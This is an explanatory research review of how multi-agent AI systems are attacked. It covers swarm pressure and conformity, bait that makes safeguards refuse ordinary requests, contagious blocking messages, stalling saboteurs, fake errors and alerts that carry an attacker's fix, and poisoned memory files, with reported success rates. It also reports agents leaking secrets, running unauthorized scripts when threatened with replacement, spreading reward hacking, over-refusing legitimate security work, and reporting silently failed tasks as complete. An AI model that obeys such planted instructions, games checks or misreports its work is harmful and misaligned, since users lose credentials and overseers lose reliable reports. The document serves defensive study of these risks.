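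Direct demands worked in another test. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes nine coding agents, each built on a different model and holding a secret access token, that had to fix a broken pricing service. On a help forum, 24 other agents demanded the token and asked the coding agent to run an installation script in exchange for help. Over 181 trials, the coding agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time, compared with 2% and 0% on an ordinary help forum. Unlike Check Point's peers, these had something to offer, and most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* that the agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often when told that failure would get them replaced.

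Apparent agreement can also be persuasive without any change of course. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models do this even when the majority is wrong. *Frontier models cave to peer pressure*, an informal summary of research from Waterloo, describes 22,500 trials in which models were told that other named AI models, none of which were actually running, had agreed on a wrong answer. Two named models were enough to make the tested model give way, and it sometimes worked out the right answer in its notes before submitting the wrong one. If accusations work similarly, an agent could have good reasons to think Charlie innocent and still join the thread.

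Approval from whoever judges the work seems to strengthen the effect. In one experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 94% of agents that had seen a colleague's cheat accepted broke the rules themselves, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026). In a separate experiment, a reviewing AI rejected almost every cheat, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated. Upvotes on an accusation could have the same effect as acceptance. Some models are less easily influenced. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it had seen an accepted cheat.

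These results help explain the campaign against Charlie. An agent that arrived later saw Bob's claim, but it also saw dozens of peers voicing suspicion, many of which had presumably dealt with Charlie for weeks without complaint. That looks a lot like Check Point's reversals. It also suggests a quieter attack than Alice's. Instead of telling the team not to trust the reviewer, an attacker could have several agents mention that they used to send it their changes and have stopped, which would leave the reviewer no accusation to answer.

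No published experiment seems to have tried this, but existing designs would need only small changes. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), one member of a four-agent team posts a single message to the team chat, saying either that it cheated on a broken test or that it left the test failing and explained why. Researchers could replace that message with an accusation against a teammate in some teams and a remark about no longer working with that teammate in others, then count how many agents shun the teammate. A third group could see the accusation along with one objection. Laurmaa points out that in Solomon Asch's experiments on human conformity in the 1950s, a dissenting ally made people less likely to follow a wrong majority. If agents respond the same way, the downvotes on the "witch hunt" comment removed one of Charlie's better protections.

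The damage might also be hard to trace. In Check Point's experiment, the agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had changed course. It never gave a teammate as the reason, and about 90% of the time it gave no reason. An agent that stopped working with Charlie might likewise leave no record of the thread that changed its behaviour. Someone who later proved the accusation false would struggle to tell which agents still needed to know.

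## How can a false alarm make agents stop work?

Anyone who can make a cautious agent suspicious can stop its work. An attacker can trigger a safeguard with harmless bait, order agents to halt, or raise so many concerns that a group takes far longer to finish. In laboratory tests, bait made some safety filters reject almost every legitimate request, though other filters mostly resisted it. There is much less evidence about orders to halt. Stopping is often still the right response to a warning, but it is a poor default when the work protects something.

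### Why one alarm can be enough

Suppose the release agent in the code repository holds every release that any colleague reports as unsafe. This rule causes little delay while reports are rare and honest, but it lets any agent on the team stop a release. If each of 20 agents independently has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm by honest mistake on a given day, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. An attacker can make a false alarm more likely by picking the agent that is easiest to alarm and trying different bait until it reacts.

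The attacker also spends less effort than the defender. If a human needs four hours to clear each alarm, six well-timed alarms stop the project for a full day, and the attacker may need only a few minutes to write them.

### Baiting the safeguards

Many AI systems have a safeguard that rejects unsafe requests. It can be trained into the model or be a separate model that reads each request first. Researchers have mostly worried about harmful requests that get past safeguards, but *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in 2024) examines whether an attacker could make a safeguard reject harmless requests.

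In the main test, the attacker added a short string to the template that a user's software wraps around every request. An automated search had produced the string by starting from openly harmful text and cutting it down until it looked like nonsense but still triggered the safeguard. The user then asked ordinary questions about mathematics, programming or general knowledge. When the attacker could inspect the safeguard's internals, a string of about 40 characters made Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta, reject 98.8% of these questions. An attacker who could only send queries and see the answers reached 85%. This query-only attack worked on 53% of requests to GPT-3.5 and on fewer than 16% to GPT-4o.

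Zhang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning protects GPT-4o, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o does not normally reason at length before it answers. Newer safeguards were sometimes easier to fool. The attack succeeded 54% of the time on the first Llama Guard and 84% of the time on the third when the string was at a random place in the request. Two existing defences weakened the attack, but they left the safeguard catching fewer than 30% of truly harmful requests.

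A 15.5% rejection rate may be tolerable for a person, who can ask again, but an agent may make dozens of requests in one task. If 20 requests each had that chance of rejection, independently of the others, the agent would complete the task without a rejection only 3% of the time. Real rejections probably cluster on certain kinds of request, so the agent's chance of avoiding them all could be much higher, but longer tasks still give bait more chances to work.

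Tampering with a template requires access to the victim's software, but later attackers only needed to write something the model would read. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that plants texts in the document collections that some models search before answering. Each text diverted the model from the user's question to a forbidden one, which the model then refused to answer. With one planted text per target question, among millions of genuine documents, the attack blocked 79% of GPT-4's answers on one set of questions and about 25% on two others. These figures exclude questions that the system could not answer without an attack.

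*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (November 2026) extends the problem of false alarms to agents that use tools. It points out that the standard tests of prompt injection count harmful actions, such as leaking data, but a planted risk signal can cause harm by making an agent refuse legitimate work. The proposed defence labels the source of each risk signal and has the agent verify the signal before it refuses.

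The planted text can look like a warning. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) put text styled as a security notice into the files of software projects. The coding agent they tested had to rate the risk of each of its actions. It rated none as high-risk in clean projects, but after reading the planted text it rated ordinary development steps as medium and high risk, which would have blocked them. The paper does not give the number of false ratings. The text also stays in the project, where it can affect agents that other developers start weeks later.

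At least one attack of this kind has hit a live system. Anthropic had published a test string that made its Claude models refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals, as Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains. Someone posted the string on a Wikipedia talk page that a scheduled Claude agent read. According to *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a first-person account of the incident, every run that fetched the page failed. Finding the cause took twelve hours because the session stopped without an error message, which looked like a timeout or an ordinary bug. The first clue was a usage policy violation in the logs, which made it look as if the agent had caused the problem.

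Frichette notes that Anthropic had removed the behaviour by May 2026. A single published string is easy to disable, but bait found by an automated search is harder to get rid of because the attacker can run the search again.

### Allergies in network security

Network defenders faced a similar problem twenty years ago. They built systems that automatically generated filter rules, known as signatures, to stop new computer worms faster than humans could study them. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker could make these systems block legitimate traffic, much as an allergy makes the immune system attack something harmless.

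*Paper 4* (2007), a reader's notes on the work, explains the weakness. One part of the system flags suspicious traffic, and another compares the flagged samples and often takes the longest run of bytes they share as the signature. The two parts use different methods, so the signature may not describe what made the traffic suspicious. For example, an attacker could send a burst of worm-like messages that all contain the address of an online shop's checkout page. The system might choose that address as its signature and block every customer who tries to pay.

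In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok argue that when normal traffic has certain common features, it does not work to test each new signature against a sample of that traffic and discard it if it blocks anything. They describe two attacks that get past this check. For instance, a sample of last month's traffic will probably lack pages added this morning, and may lack rarely visited pages that matter a great deal.

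Agents that write blocking rules after an incident could also be tricked into blocking harmless things. Suppose the reviewer agent collects bug reports that contain prompt injections and bans whatever they have in common. An attacker could file ten reports with real injections, each mentioning version 4.2 of the library. The detector would correctly flag all ten, but the resulting rule would block a harmless library. Nobody appears to have tried this on language-model agents. If it worked, it could do more lasting damage than ordinary bait, because the rule would keep blocking the library after the attack ended.

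### A planted security drill

An attacker can also skip the detectors and tell agents to stop. Shapira and colleagues describe one such attempt, in which an editable "constitution" included a shutdown holiday that the researcher had named "Agents' Security Test Day". The holiday led the agent Ash to send a manipulative email to another agent, Flux.

Shapira and colleagues describe this only as an attempt and do not report that Flux shut down. The case is evidence that an agent will pass on an order to halt, but not that other agents will obey it.

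The table of banned members in the same document worked better because Ash could remove people from the Discord server, and did so, whereas shutting down Flux depended on Flux. False orders to stop are probably most dangerous when they reach an agent that can enforce them on others, such as one that can revoke access or cancel jobs.

The disguise may also have mattered, since Shapira and colleagues think a holiday arouses less suspicion than an explicit rule. A security test is an especially good cover because real drills also involve strange messages and sudden shutdowns. Ash also sent the constitution to a third agent, Jarvis, and explained it without the researcher asking. If Jarvis had adopted it, the researcher could have given orders to both agents by editing one document.

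### Contagious blocking

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an instruction that keeps coming back, whereas Flux only had to ignore one email. In the experiments, an agent counts as blocked if, from some point on, it gives the same useless response at every turn. The response repeats the instruction, so the agent feeds it back to itself and sends it to its neighbours, which do the same. In principle, this blocks every agent that has a path to the first one.

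They tested this on AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks for building groups of agents, with ten trials per setting. For comparison, they also tested a simpler injected command that told an agent to repeat its last action and ask others to do the same. With ten agents that could all see one another's messages, the average share of blocked agents was as follows.

| Model | AutoGen, contagious | AutoGen, simpler | Camel, contagious | Camel, simpler |
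|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 52% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 44% | 54% | 53% |

The contagious version was clearly stronger than the simpler command on GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. On Gemini 2.0 Flash it was clearly stronger only in AutoGen, and on GPT-3.5-turbo it did no better. In these groups its effect peaked within about two turns. The structure of the network also affected the results. When every agent communicated through one central agent, the attack blocked between 92% and 98% of the group in about four turns. A team that sends all its warnings through one coordinator has a similar structure.

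A monitoring model that watched the conversation for dangerous content intercepted fewer than a quarter of the attacks. Its instructions told it to look for violence, pornography and similar hazards, and the blocking messages looked innocent. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of failure to agents trusting their peers' messages by default.

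The blocking message was a prompt injection and did not claim that anything was dangerous, so these figures do not measure how far a false warning would spread. But a warning that tells agents to stop work and alert their colleagues has a similar structure, and it also gives them a reason to comply. The models are old, and newer ones may break out of such loops more easily.

### Stalling by asking for more checks

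A saboteur can harm a group just by slowing its work. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, tested an attack they call execution delay, in which one malicious member poses as a meticulous colleague. It raises side issues, repeats analysis that others have done and insists on exhaustive verification. The attack succeeds if the group reaches about the same answer as before but does much more work to get there.

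The groups answered 100 questions from each of six problem sets, which included school mathematics, programming and general knowledge. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini. The researchers measured how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the groups used.

| How the group worked | Increase in tokens with one delaying agent |
|---|---|
| Peers discussed and voted | 45% to 68% |
| A coordinator assigned the work | 15% to 35% |
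| Several levels of agents, with a final checker | 30% to 83% |

Accuracy mostly stayed within a few points of normal. The largest drop was on programming problems among peers, from 84% to 77%. Someone looking only at the answers would therefore have little reason to suspect an attack.

In these results, the group used more tokens but did not stop work, and the delaying agent presumably wrote many of the extra tokens itself. Delay could do more harm where time matters. An agent that asks for one more check before every patch might leave a known vulnerability open for days, and its objections would look just like those of a good reviewer. Xie and colleagues also tested removing the suspected agent from the group. Removal could stop a real saboteur, but it would also give an attacker a reason to accuse the most careful agent of stalling.

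Safeguards can stall work too, because an agent usually has to wait for its safeguard's decision before it acts. The main attack in *From Shield to Target* used planted text to make safeguards analyse for far longer than necessary. In one test, four worker agents shared a safeguard, and a single poisoned document occupied it for more than twelve minutes. The other workers waited about two minutes or more, and the group's output fell by 23%.

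Better models may not solve this. The paper reports that more capable safeguards can get stuck for longer because they follow the planted structure more faithfully. But its results are mixed. In a test with web pages, the attack slowed GPT-4o-mini almost 28-fold but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only about 7-fold.

### When stopping is the safe choice

A designer must decide what happens when a safeguard does not respond in time. The usual security advice is to fail closed, which means blocking the action until someone has checked it. The alternative is to fail open, which means letting the action proceed.

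*From Shield to Target* compared the two policies in a small experiment. An agent attempted ten tasks in an online shop whose pages contained the planted text, and the safeguard had 30 seconds to judge each action. Without an attack or a time limit, the agent completed five tasks. When the safeguard failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. When the safeguard failed open, the agent completed six, but in one of them it submitted a payment after ten of its safety checks had timed out. With only ten tasks, the differences in completion could easily be chance. The payment shows more clearly that failing open can let an agent spend money unchecked, which most shops would consider worse than losing a sale.

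Stopping is the better choice when a needless stop does little harm and a wrong action is hard to undo. This was true of the reviewer's warning about version 4.2, which was correct: the release could go out a day late, but nobody could take back the stolen keys. The stop also has to achieve its purpose. One of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had no tool for deleting a message, so it disabled its whole email client to keep a secret, without checking that the secret was gone.

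People also have to notice when an agent has stopped and be able to get it working again. The scheduled agent that read Wikipedia made this hard because its runs failed without alerting anyone. If it had sent its owner a message naming the last page it read, finding the cause might have taken minutes.

The case for stopping weakens when an attacker can repeat the alarm. A one-day delay is worth accepting to avoid a theft, but an attacker who can raise the same alarm every morning can delay the release indefinitely, even though each decision to stop may look sensible. A designer therefore has to consider how often an outsider can trigger a stop, as well as how much one stop disrupts work, and to favour pauses that are short and easy to reverse.

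### When the stopped work is protective

Some work is meant to reduce an existing danger, and stopping it leaves the danger in place. The forged warning about version 4.2 would do this if customers were already running version 4.1, which has a security hole. Holding the update would leave them exposed for as long as the investigation lasted, even though it would look cautious.

Monitoring has the same problem. An attacker who uses an alarm to stop a monitor, but not the agents it watches, has removed a defence. This happened in one experiment in *From Shield to Target*, where a safeguard ran out of its processing budget and let through malicious content that it would normally have blocked. Stopping the watched agents along with their monitor prevents this, but it also lets anyone who can disable the monitor stop the agents too.

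A malicious program could contain a string, such as the Claude test string, that may make an AI analyst stop before reporting anything. A system that treats the missing report as a pass would then accept the program. Frichette's real-world examples of the test string include an article on "vibe reversing" malware, which means taking malicious programs apart with the help of AI.

Protective agents may also be easier to alarm than others, because their ordinary work is full of things that look dangerous. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defended computer networks against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, and nobody had planted bait in them. The models refused 12% overall, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. They refused 44% of requests for help with system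 hardening (closing off ways into a computer), 34% of those about analysing malware, and none about reading logs.

The models refused 22% of requests that mentioned authorization and 12% of those that did not. Part of this gap could be because the requests that mentioned authorization were harder, but when the researchers removed the claims of authorization from the same requests, refusals fell from 22% to 14%. The models may have learned that attackers often claim to have permission. Operators who start a defensive agent's instructions by stating that it is authorized to handle threats may therefore make it more likely to refuse.

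The three models in the study date from 2024, and current ones may refuse less, but refusals still happen. SANS, a security training organization, relays a 2026 case in which Claude Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether bait stops defensive agents more often than others. An easy test would be to plant the same bait in front of an agent that patches software and an agent that writes product descriptions. The consequences of stopping would probably differ too. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused request or do the job by hand, while an agent may fail silently and report the task as complete. If the patching agent did this, the security hole would stay open while the software's owner believed it was fixed.

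## How can a false warning lead agents to adopt an attacker's fix?

A false warning can lead agents to adopt an attacker's fix because warnings usually come with advice, and an agent that believes the warning has a reason to follow the advice quickly. Security researchers have used fake errors and alerts to make coding agents run an attacker's commands, and in one series of tests this worked 85% of the time. In those tests, the false report came from a software tool. It is less clear how often agents adopt a fix that another agent recommends, because the experiments on messages between agents used other kinds of instruction.

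### A reason, a deadline and a remedy

If a stranger told the release agent in the code repository to go back to version 4.1, the agent would probably want to know why. The forged warning gives it a reason by claiming that version 4.2 steals keys. It also gives the agent a reason to hurry, since more keys could leak while it checks. Finally, the warning names a remedy, which is the part the attacker needs most. An agent that believed the warning but chose its own remedy might remove the library altogether, and then the attacker couldn't use the hole in version 4.1.

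People have fallen for the same trick. In 2002, a chain email told Windows users that a file called jdbgmgr.exe was a virus, and that they should find it, delete it, and warn everyone in their address book. The file was a normal part of Windows, so users who looked for it found it, which seemed to confirm the warning. In 2023, emails warned owners of WordPress websites about a vulnerability that did not exist and offered a "patch" that installed a back door. In 2025, fake security alerts on thousands of GitHub projects warned developers about a suspicious login and sent them to an app that asked for control of their code.

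Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested a similar attack on agents built on ten models. A tool returned a fake error message instead of a result, with an instruction the agent supposedly had to follow to get the result. The instruction was to do something harmful, such as shut down a running program. The attack worked 39% of the time on average, ranging from 1% for GPT-5 to 85% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

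A harmful instruction without this excuse worked only 20% of the time, but it was placed in the tool's description, which could explain the difference. GPT-5 followed 49% of the instructions in descriptions and almost none in errors. Another attack from the same benchmark is a fairer comparison. In that attack, the tool's response pretended to come from the user and announced a more urgent task, and it worked 46% of the time. The fake error did better on four of the ten models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, and worse on the other six. A made-up problem with a remedy attached is therefore an effective excuse, but on average it worked no better than posing as the user.

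Posing as the user was also the most common trick in an experiment in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026). An email assistant had permission to read messages but not to send any. An attacking model sent it emails written to make sending a reply look appropriate, and revised the ones that failed. The attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for unrevised emails. Many of the successful emails contained a forged earlier message in which the user gave permission. The best ones also worked unchanged on three other models, between 63% and 93% of the time.

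In a second version, the attacking model had to rely on arguments, such as the harm that would follow if the assistant did nothing. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-5.2. Some of those successes broke the rules by claiming that the user had agreed, so the evidence for urgency alone is weaker than the evidence for false authority, though a forged warning can use both.

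Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's prompt injection filters on pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, that clause falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. The filters did little better than chance at telling the two emails apart, since neither contained phrases typical of an attack.

They also prove that an agent must respond the same way to a real emergency and a fake one if it still can't tell them apart after checking everything it can. If it adopts the recommended fix 10% of the time, attacks rarely succeed, but the agent also rejects 90% of the real fixes. To do better on both, it needs evidence that distinguishes the two cases. The proof doesn't establish how often agents face such cases, which depends on what they can check.

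### Fake errors with a fix attached

The 85% figure comes from an attack that used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from other companies' software. The key for submitting reports is visible in a website's code, so outsiders can submit them. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes how the security company Tenet sent Sentry fake error reports whose "Resolution" section contained a command. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent ran the command with the developer's privileges. The attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, even when the agents had instructions to ignore untrusted data. Tenet sells protection against attacks on agents, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

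Tenet reported the problem to Sentry in June 2026. Sentry declined to fix the underlying cause and added a filter for one string. An attacker could presumably get around the filter by rewording.

In a later attack, Tenet planted a fake alert, an "urgent diagnostic", in the monitoring service Datadog, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. When an engineer then asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the attacker's command and gave away passwords and cloud credentials. Tenet found more than 2,700 keys on the public internet that would let an outsider plant such an alert.

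In both attacks, a human had already asked the agent to look for problems and fix them, so the attacker only had to supply a convincing remedy. An attacker who sends an unprompted warning in a peer's name must also persuade the agent to stop what it is doing. Forged peer warnings could therefore succeed less often.

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes the attack closest to the forged warning about version 4.2. It studies agents that keep computer systems running by reading telemetry (logs and measurements) and repairing faults. Outsiders can influence telemetry because a system records the requests they send. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) reports that false data led these agents to make harmful repairs, including downgrading a package to a vulnerable version. Going back to version 4.1 is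 the same mistake. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that cleaning the telemetry before the agents read it blocked these attacks without hurting the agents' normal work.

An attacker may not need to name the fix. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by their success record. An attacker falsely reports failures for the safe libraries and successes for a malicious one, and the agent then recommends the malicious library without being told to. A filter would find no command in these reports, and no single report looks very alarming.

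### Malware disguised as a security check

A July 2026 study known as Friendly Fire suggests that even agents that do security work aren't careful enough about running unknown programs. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute wrote the study, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports tests of two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Both tools were in a mode where a second AI system approves commands it considers safe and refers the rest to a human. The researchers added a malicious program to their copy of an open-source library, along with documentation that presented the program as part of a security check. They then asked each tool to test the library's security.

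With all four models, the tools ran the program without asking the user, which would have let an attacker run code on the user's machine. The researchers designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. They don't give a success rate, but they say that they repeated the attack successfully many times and that it may not always produce the same result.

In some runs, the models noticed that something was wrong but ran the program anyway. Sonnet 5 recognized that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed an inconsistency in the program. Agents in Emergence AI's Gemini town also correctly identified an attack and still used its code. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither found any. In another project, a developer had added an undisclosed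 instruction for AI agents to delete code. Claude Code detected this cruder attack and stopped.

The documentation in Friendly Fire only recommended a check and did not warn of any danger, so the study doesn't show what a false warning would add. An attacker could combine a false warning with such a recommendation by announcing an infection and offering a program that supposedly detects it. The agent would then have a reason to run the program immediately, and doing so would seem cautious.

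The AI Now Institute recommends that agents able to run arbitrary code not read untrusted data. That rule would have stopped the attack, but it would also keep the release agent from reading warnings on any channel outsiders can write to.

### When a warning repeats the attack

A useful warning describes an attack well enough for others to recognize it, and the most exact description is a quotation. A human can usually read a quoted prompt injection without harm, but an agent may follow it. If the reviewer had pasted the passage from version 4.2's documentation into its warning, the release agent would have read the text it needed to avoid in a message from an agent it trusted.

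Tenet showed that a security log can deliver an attack in this way. Its researchers sent a request containing malicious instructions to a website behind a Cloudflare firewall. The firewall blocked the request but copied it word for word into a log. When an analyst asked Claude Code to review the blocked requests, the agent followed the instructions in the log. It changed the settings that direct visitors to the organization's website, sending them to the attacker's domain instead, then reported the problem as resolved. The domain takeover succeeded nine times out of ten, according to SecurityWeek.

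Investigators need accurate logs, so defenders can't just stop recording what attackers write. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that an accurate log therefore carries the attacker's text to everyone who later reads it. It also warns that an agent investigating intrusions may repeat false evidence from a log in its report, and that a human analyst may believe it because the agent's other findings have been reliable. The paper proposes keeping text that outsiders wrote separate from the rest of the record and marking it as data.

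A peer could instead describe the attack in its own words. This keeps the original commands out of the warning, but it can make a false fix more convincing. Tenet sent Sentry another fake report, which Sentry's AI agent, Seer, read and summarized. Seer presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, and a coding agent that trusted Seer ran the attacker's code. The coding agent had less reason to be suspicious than if it had read the report itself, because the fix came from Seer and read like the result of an analysis.

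A warning that quotes an attack can therefore pass on a prompt injection, and one that summarizes it can pass on a false remedy. The reviewer could avoid both by reporting only which version is affected and where it found the passage. The warning would be less helpful, because the release agent would have to work out the remedy itself.

### Fake updates and instructions from peers

Some agents refuse to pass such material on. In the laboratory of Shapira and colleagues, one agent decoded Sam's "Protocol Sync" notice and would not publish it. The notice posed as a critical software update with its own version number, but the agent called the hidden instructions "data exfiltration" and "harm amplification". It kept refusing when Sam claimed to be an authorized tester. When Sam also tried more than 14 variations of fake administrator tags to unlock forbidden content, the agent answered that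 such tags gave no one authority.

Shapira and colleagues describe their tests as simple case studies without much scale or variety, and warn that a failed attack may still work under other conditions. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. The study also left out some unsuccessful attempts, so it cannot show how often agents refuse.

The test also involved only an agent that might send the notice. Nobody published the notice, so the study didn't measure whether other agents would adopt the "update". On an open forum such as Moltbook, an attacker could register an account and post the notice without any agent's help.

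Refusals can help a persistent attacker. In a laboratory test, Tenet had one AI agent write attacks against another. According to the company, the attacking agent learned something from each refusal about the wording its target would accept, and eventually the target carried out the attack. Sam's repeated attempts did not have this effect, but Sam made far fewer than an automated attacker could.

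Paul and Nandy (2026, *Beyond Single-Model Injection*) measured how often agents follow malicious instructions that reach them through other agents. They built a group of six agents to analyse financial documents, with separate agents for tasks such as finding documents, running calculations and checking compliance. They tried 50 attack texts of each type and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role.

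| How the attack used another agent's message | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The message contained hidden instructions | 36% |
| The message imitated the format of a system message | 34% |
| A very long message crowded out the receiver's own instructions | 28% |
| The message led the receiver to request work from agents it would not normally use | 26% |

The overall rate was 31%. With 50 attempts each, the best and worst methods differed by only five successes, which could be chance. Paul and Nandy tested three models from 2024 and reported the highest result for each type of attack, so the rates are higher than a typical model would produce. An attacker who adapts to a particular target might succeed more often than their fixed set of texts did.

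Instructions in tool output succeeded 43% of the time, and those typed by a user succeeded 19% of the time. Agents were misled more easily by peers than by users, but less easily than by tool output. This only partly agrees with *The Dark Side of LLMs*, where agents followed requests from peers more readily than attacks from other sources.

These figures show that agents often act on instructions they shouldn't take from their peers. Paul and Nandy do not describe any of the attack texts as a warning, so the figures don't measure how well warnings work. Presenting an instruction as a fix for an urgent problem could make it more persuasive or make the receiver more careful.

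Their definition of success would also miss some of the attacks that matter here. The release agent is allowed to choose which version of a library to ship, so if it believed a forged warning and went back to version 4.1, it would be acting within its role, and the attack would be counted as a failure. A better test would measure whether the agent adopted the harmful fix, and compare the results with and without a warning attached.

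### Fixes that stay in memory

Many fixes take the form of rules, such as "use version 4.1 from now on", and an agent may save them in the files it reads when it starts work. A saved rule can affect every later session, whereas a command usually does its damage once. In one fake audit, for example, an agent wrote the attacker's text into its own system prompt.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when such a rule is already in their files. They set up a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three rules. The first told the agent to install an old version of the common software package PyYAML that had known security holes. The second told it to make every new program display the engineer's private login key, supposedly for a licence audit. The third told it to recommend an American Express card whenever the engineer asked for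 financial advice. The engineer then gave the agent an ordinary task. The table shows how often each model followed the rule in ten trials.

| Model | Installed the old package | Added code exposing the key | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 0% | 100% |

Each rule was in a different file, so the columns aren't directly comparable. The first rule most resembles an attacker's fix, because it gives a technical reason for using a vulnerable version, and three of the four models usually followed it. Opus 4.7 always refused to expose the key but installed the old package in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, it noticed the known security holes and found a safer way to do the task.

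GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it did not recognize the attack. It copied the instruction into the workspace's most trusted file, which Codex loads at the start of every session, and told the engineer to install the package. It seems to have mistaken the instruction for useful project knowledge that future sessions should see. A careful agent might save a peer's advice in the same way after a security scare.

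Agents that did recognize an attack sometimes wrote their own security rules. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 often replaced the rule about the login key with one against exposing secrets. Opus 4.7 was more hesitant to edit the files. It usually ignored the credit card rule, told the engineer that it looked like an attack and offered to delete it. This respects the engineer's authority, but the rule stays in the file until someone answers, and a weaker model in another session might follow it.

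Leaving a rule in place can also make it more convincing. In one series, Haiku 4.5 followed the login key rule in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones. By then, the code it had already written contained the malicious lines, and it was less suspicious of something the project already seemed to do.

Deleting a malicious rule and writing a better one is a good response, but an attacker might be able to exploit it by provoking the agent into banning something harmless, as in the allergy attacks on network filters. The agent would write the ban into its own memory, and later sessions might trust it because it looks like a lesson from experience. Gadgil and colleagues did not test this attack.

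They also started with the malicious rules already in place. In early trials, they had difficulty getting agents to overwrite their own memory files with outside material, which suggests that getting an agent to follow a false fix once may be easier than getting it to save the fix. But malicious instructions can reach an agent's files in other ways. People copy instruction files from public collections, and Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that Tenet's attack could leave back doors in an agent's memory and settings. In Emergence AI's Mistral town, three agents saved an attacker's code in their notes because they thought it was useful documentation, and a fix from a trusted peer could look at least as useful.

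## What do repeated false alarms do to the detection of real attacks?

Repeated false alarms make real attacks easier to miss, because the people or agents who receive them may stop trusting alarms or run out of time to check them. Attacks are rare, so even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms, and an attacker can easily add more. In laboratory experiments, people respond less often to alarms they know to be unreliable. Results from hospitals are more mixed, and the content of an alarm can matter more than the number of recent false ones. No published experiments seem to test whether a run of false warnings makes a language model less likely to act on a true one. Models don't get tired, but the systems built around them can still fail in similar ways.

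### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the agents in the code repository receive 100,000 messages, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are true, even though it judges 99% of messages correctly.

If a share *p* of messages is malicious, and the detector flags a share *d* of the malicious messages and a share *f* of the harmless ones, its credibility (the share of flagged messages that are malicious) is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, credibility depends far more on *f* than on *d*. People who forget about *p* tend to guess that credibility is near 99%, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

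Axelsson applied this argument to software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be true. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, the share would fall to 58%. But if it caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be true.

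Forged warnings lower credibility further, and a better detector does little to prevent this. The table shows what happens to the repository's channel if an attacker adds 1,000 forged warnings to the detector's alarms.

| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Credibility | Credibility with 1,000 forged warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% | 8% |
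| 0.01% | 99 | 10 | 91% | 9% |

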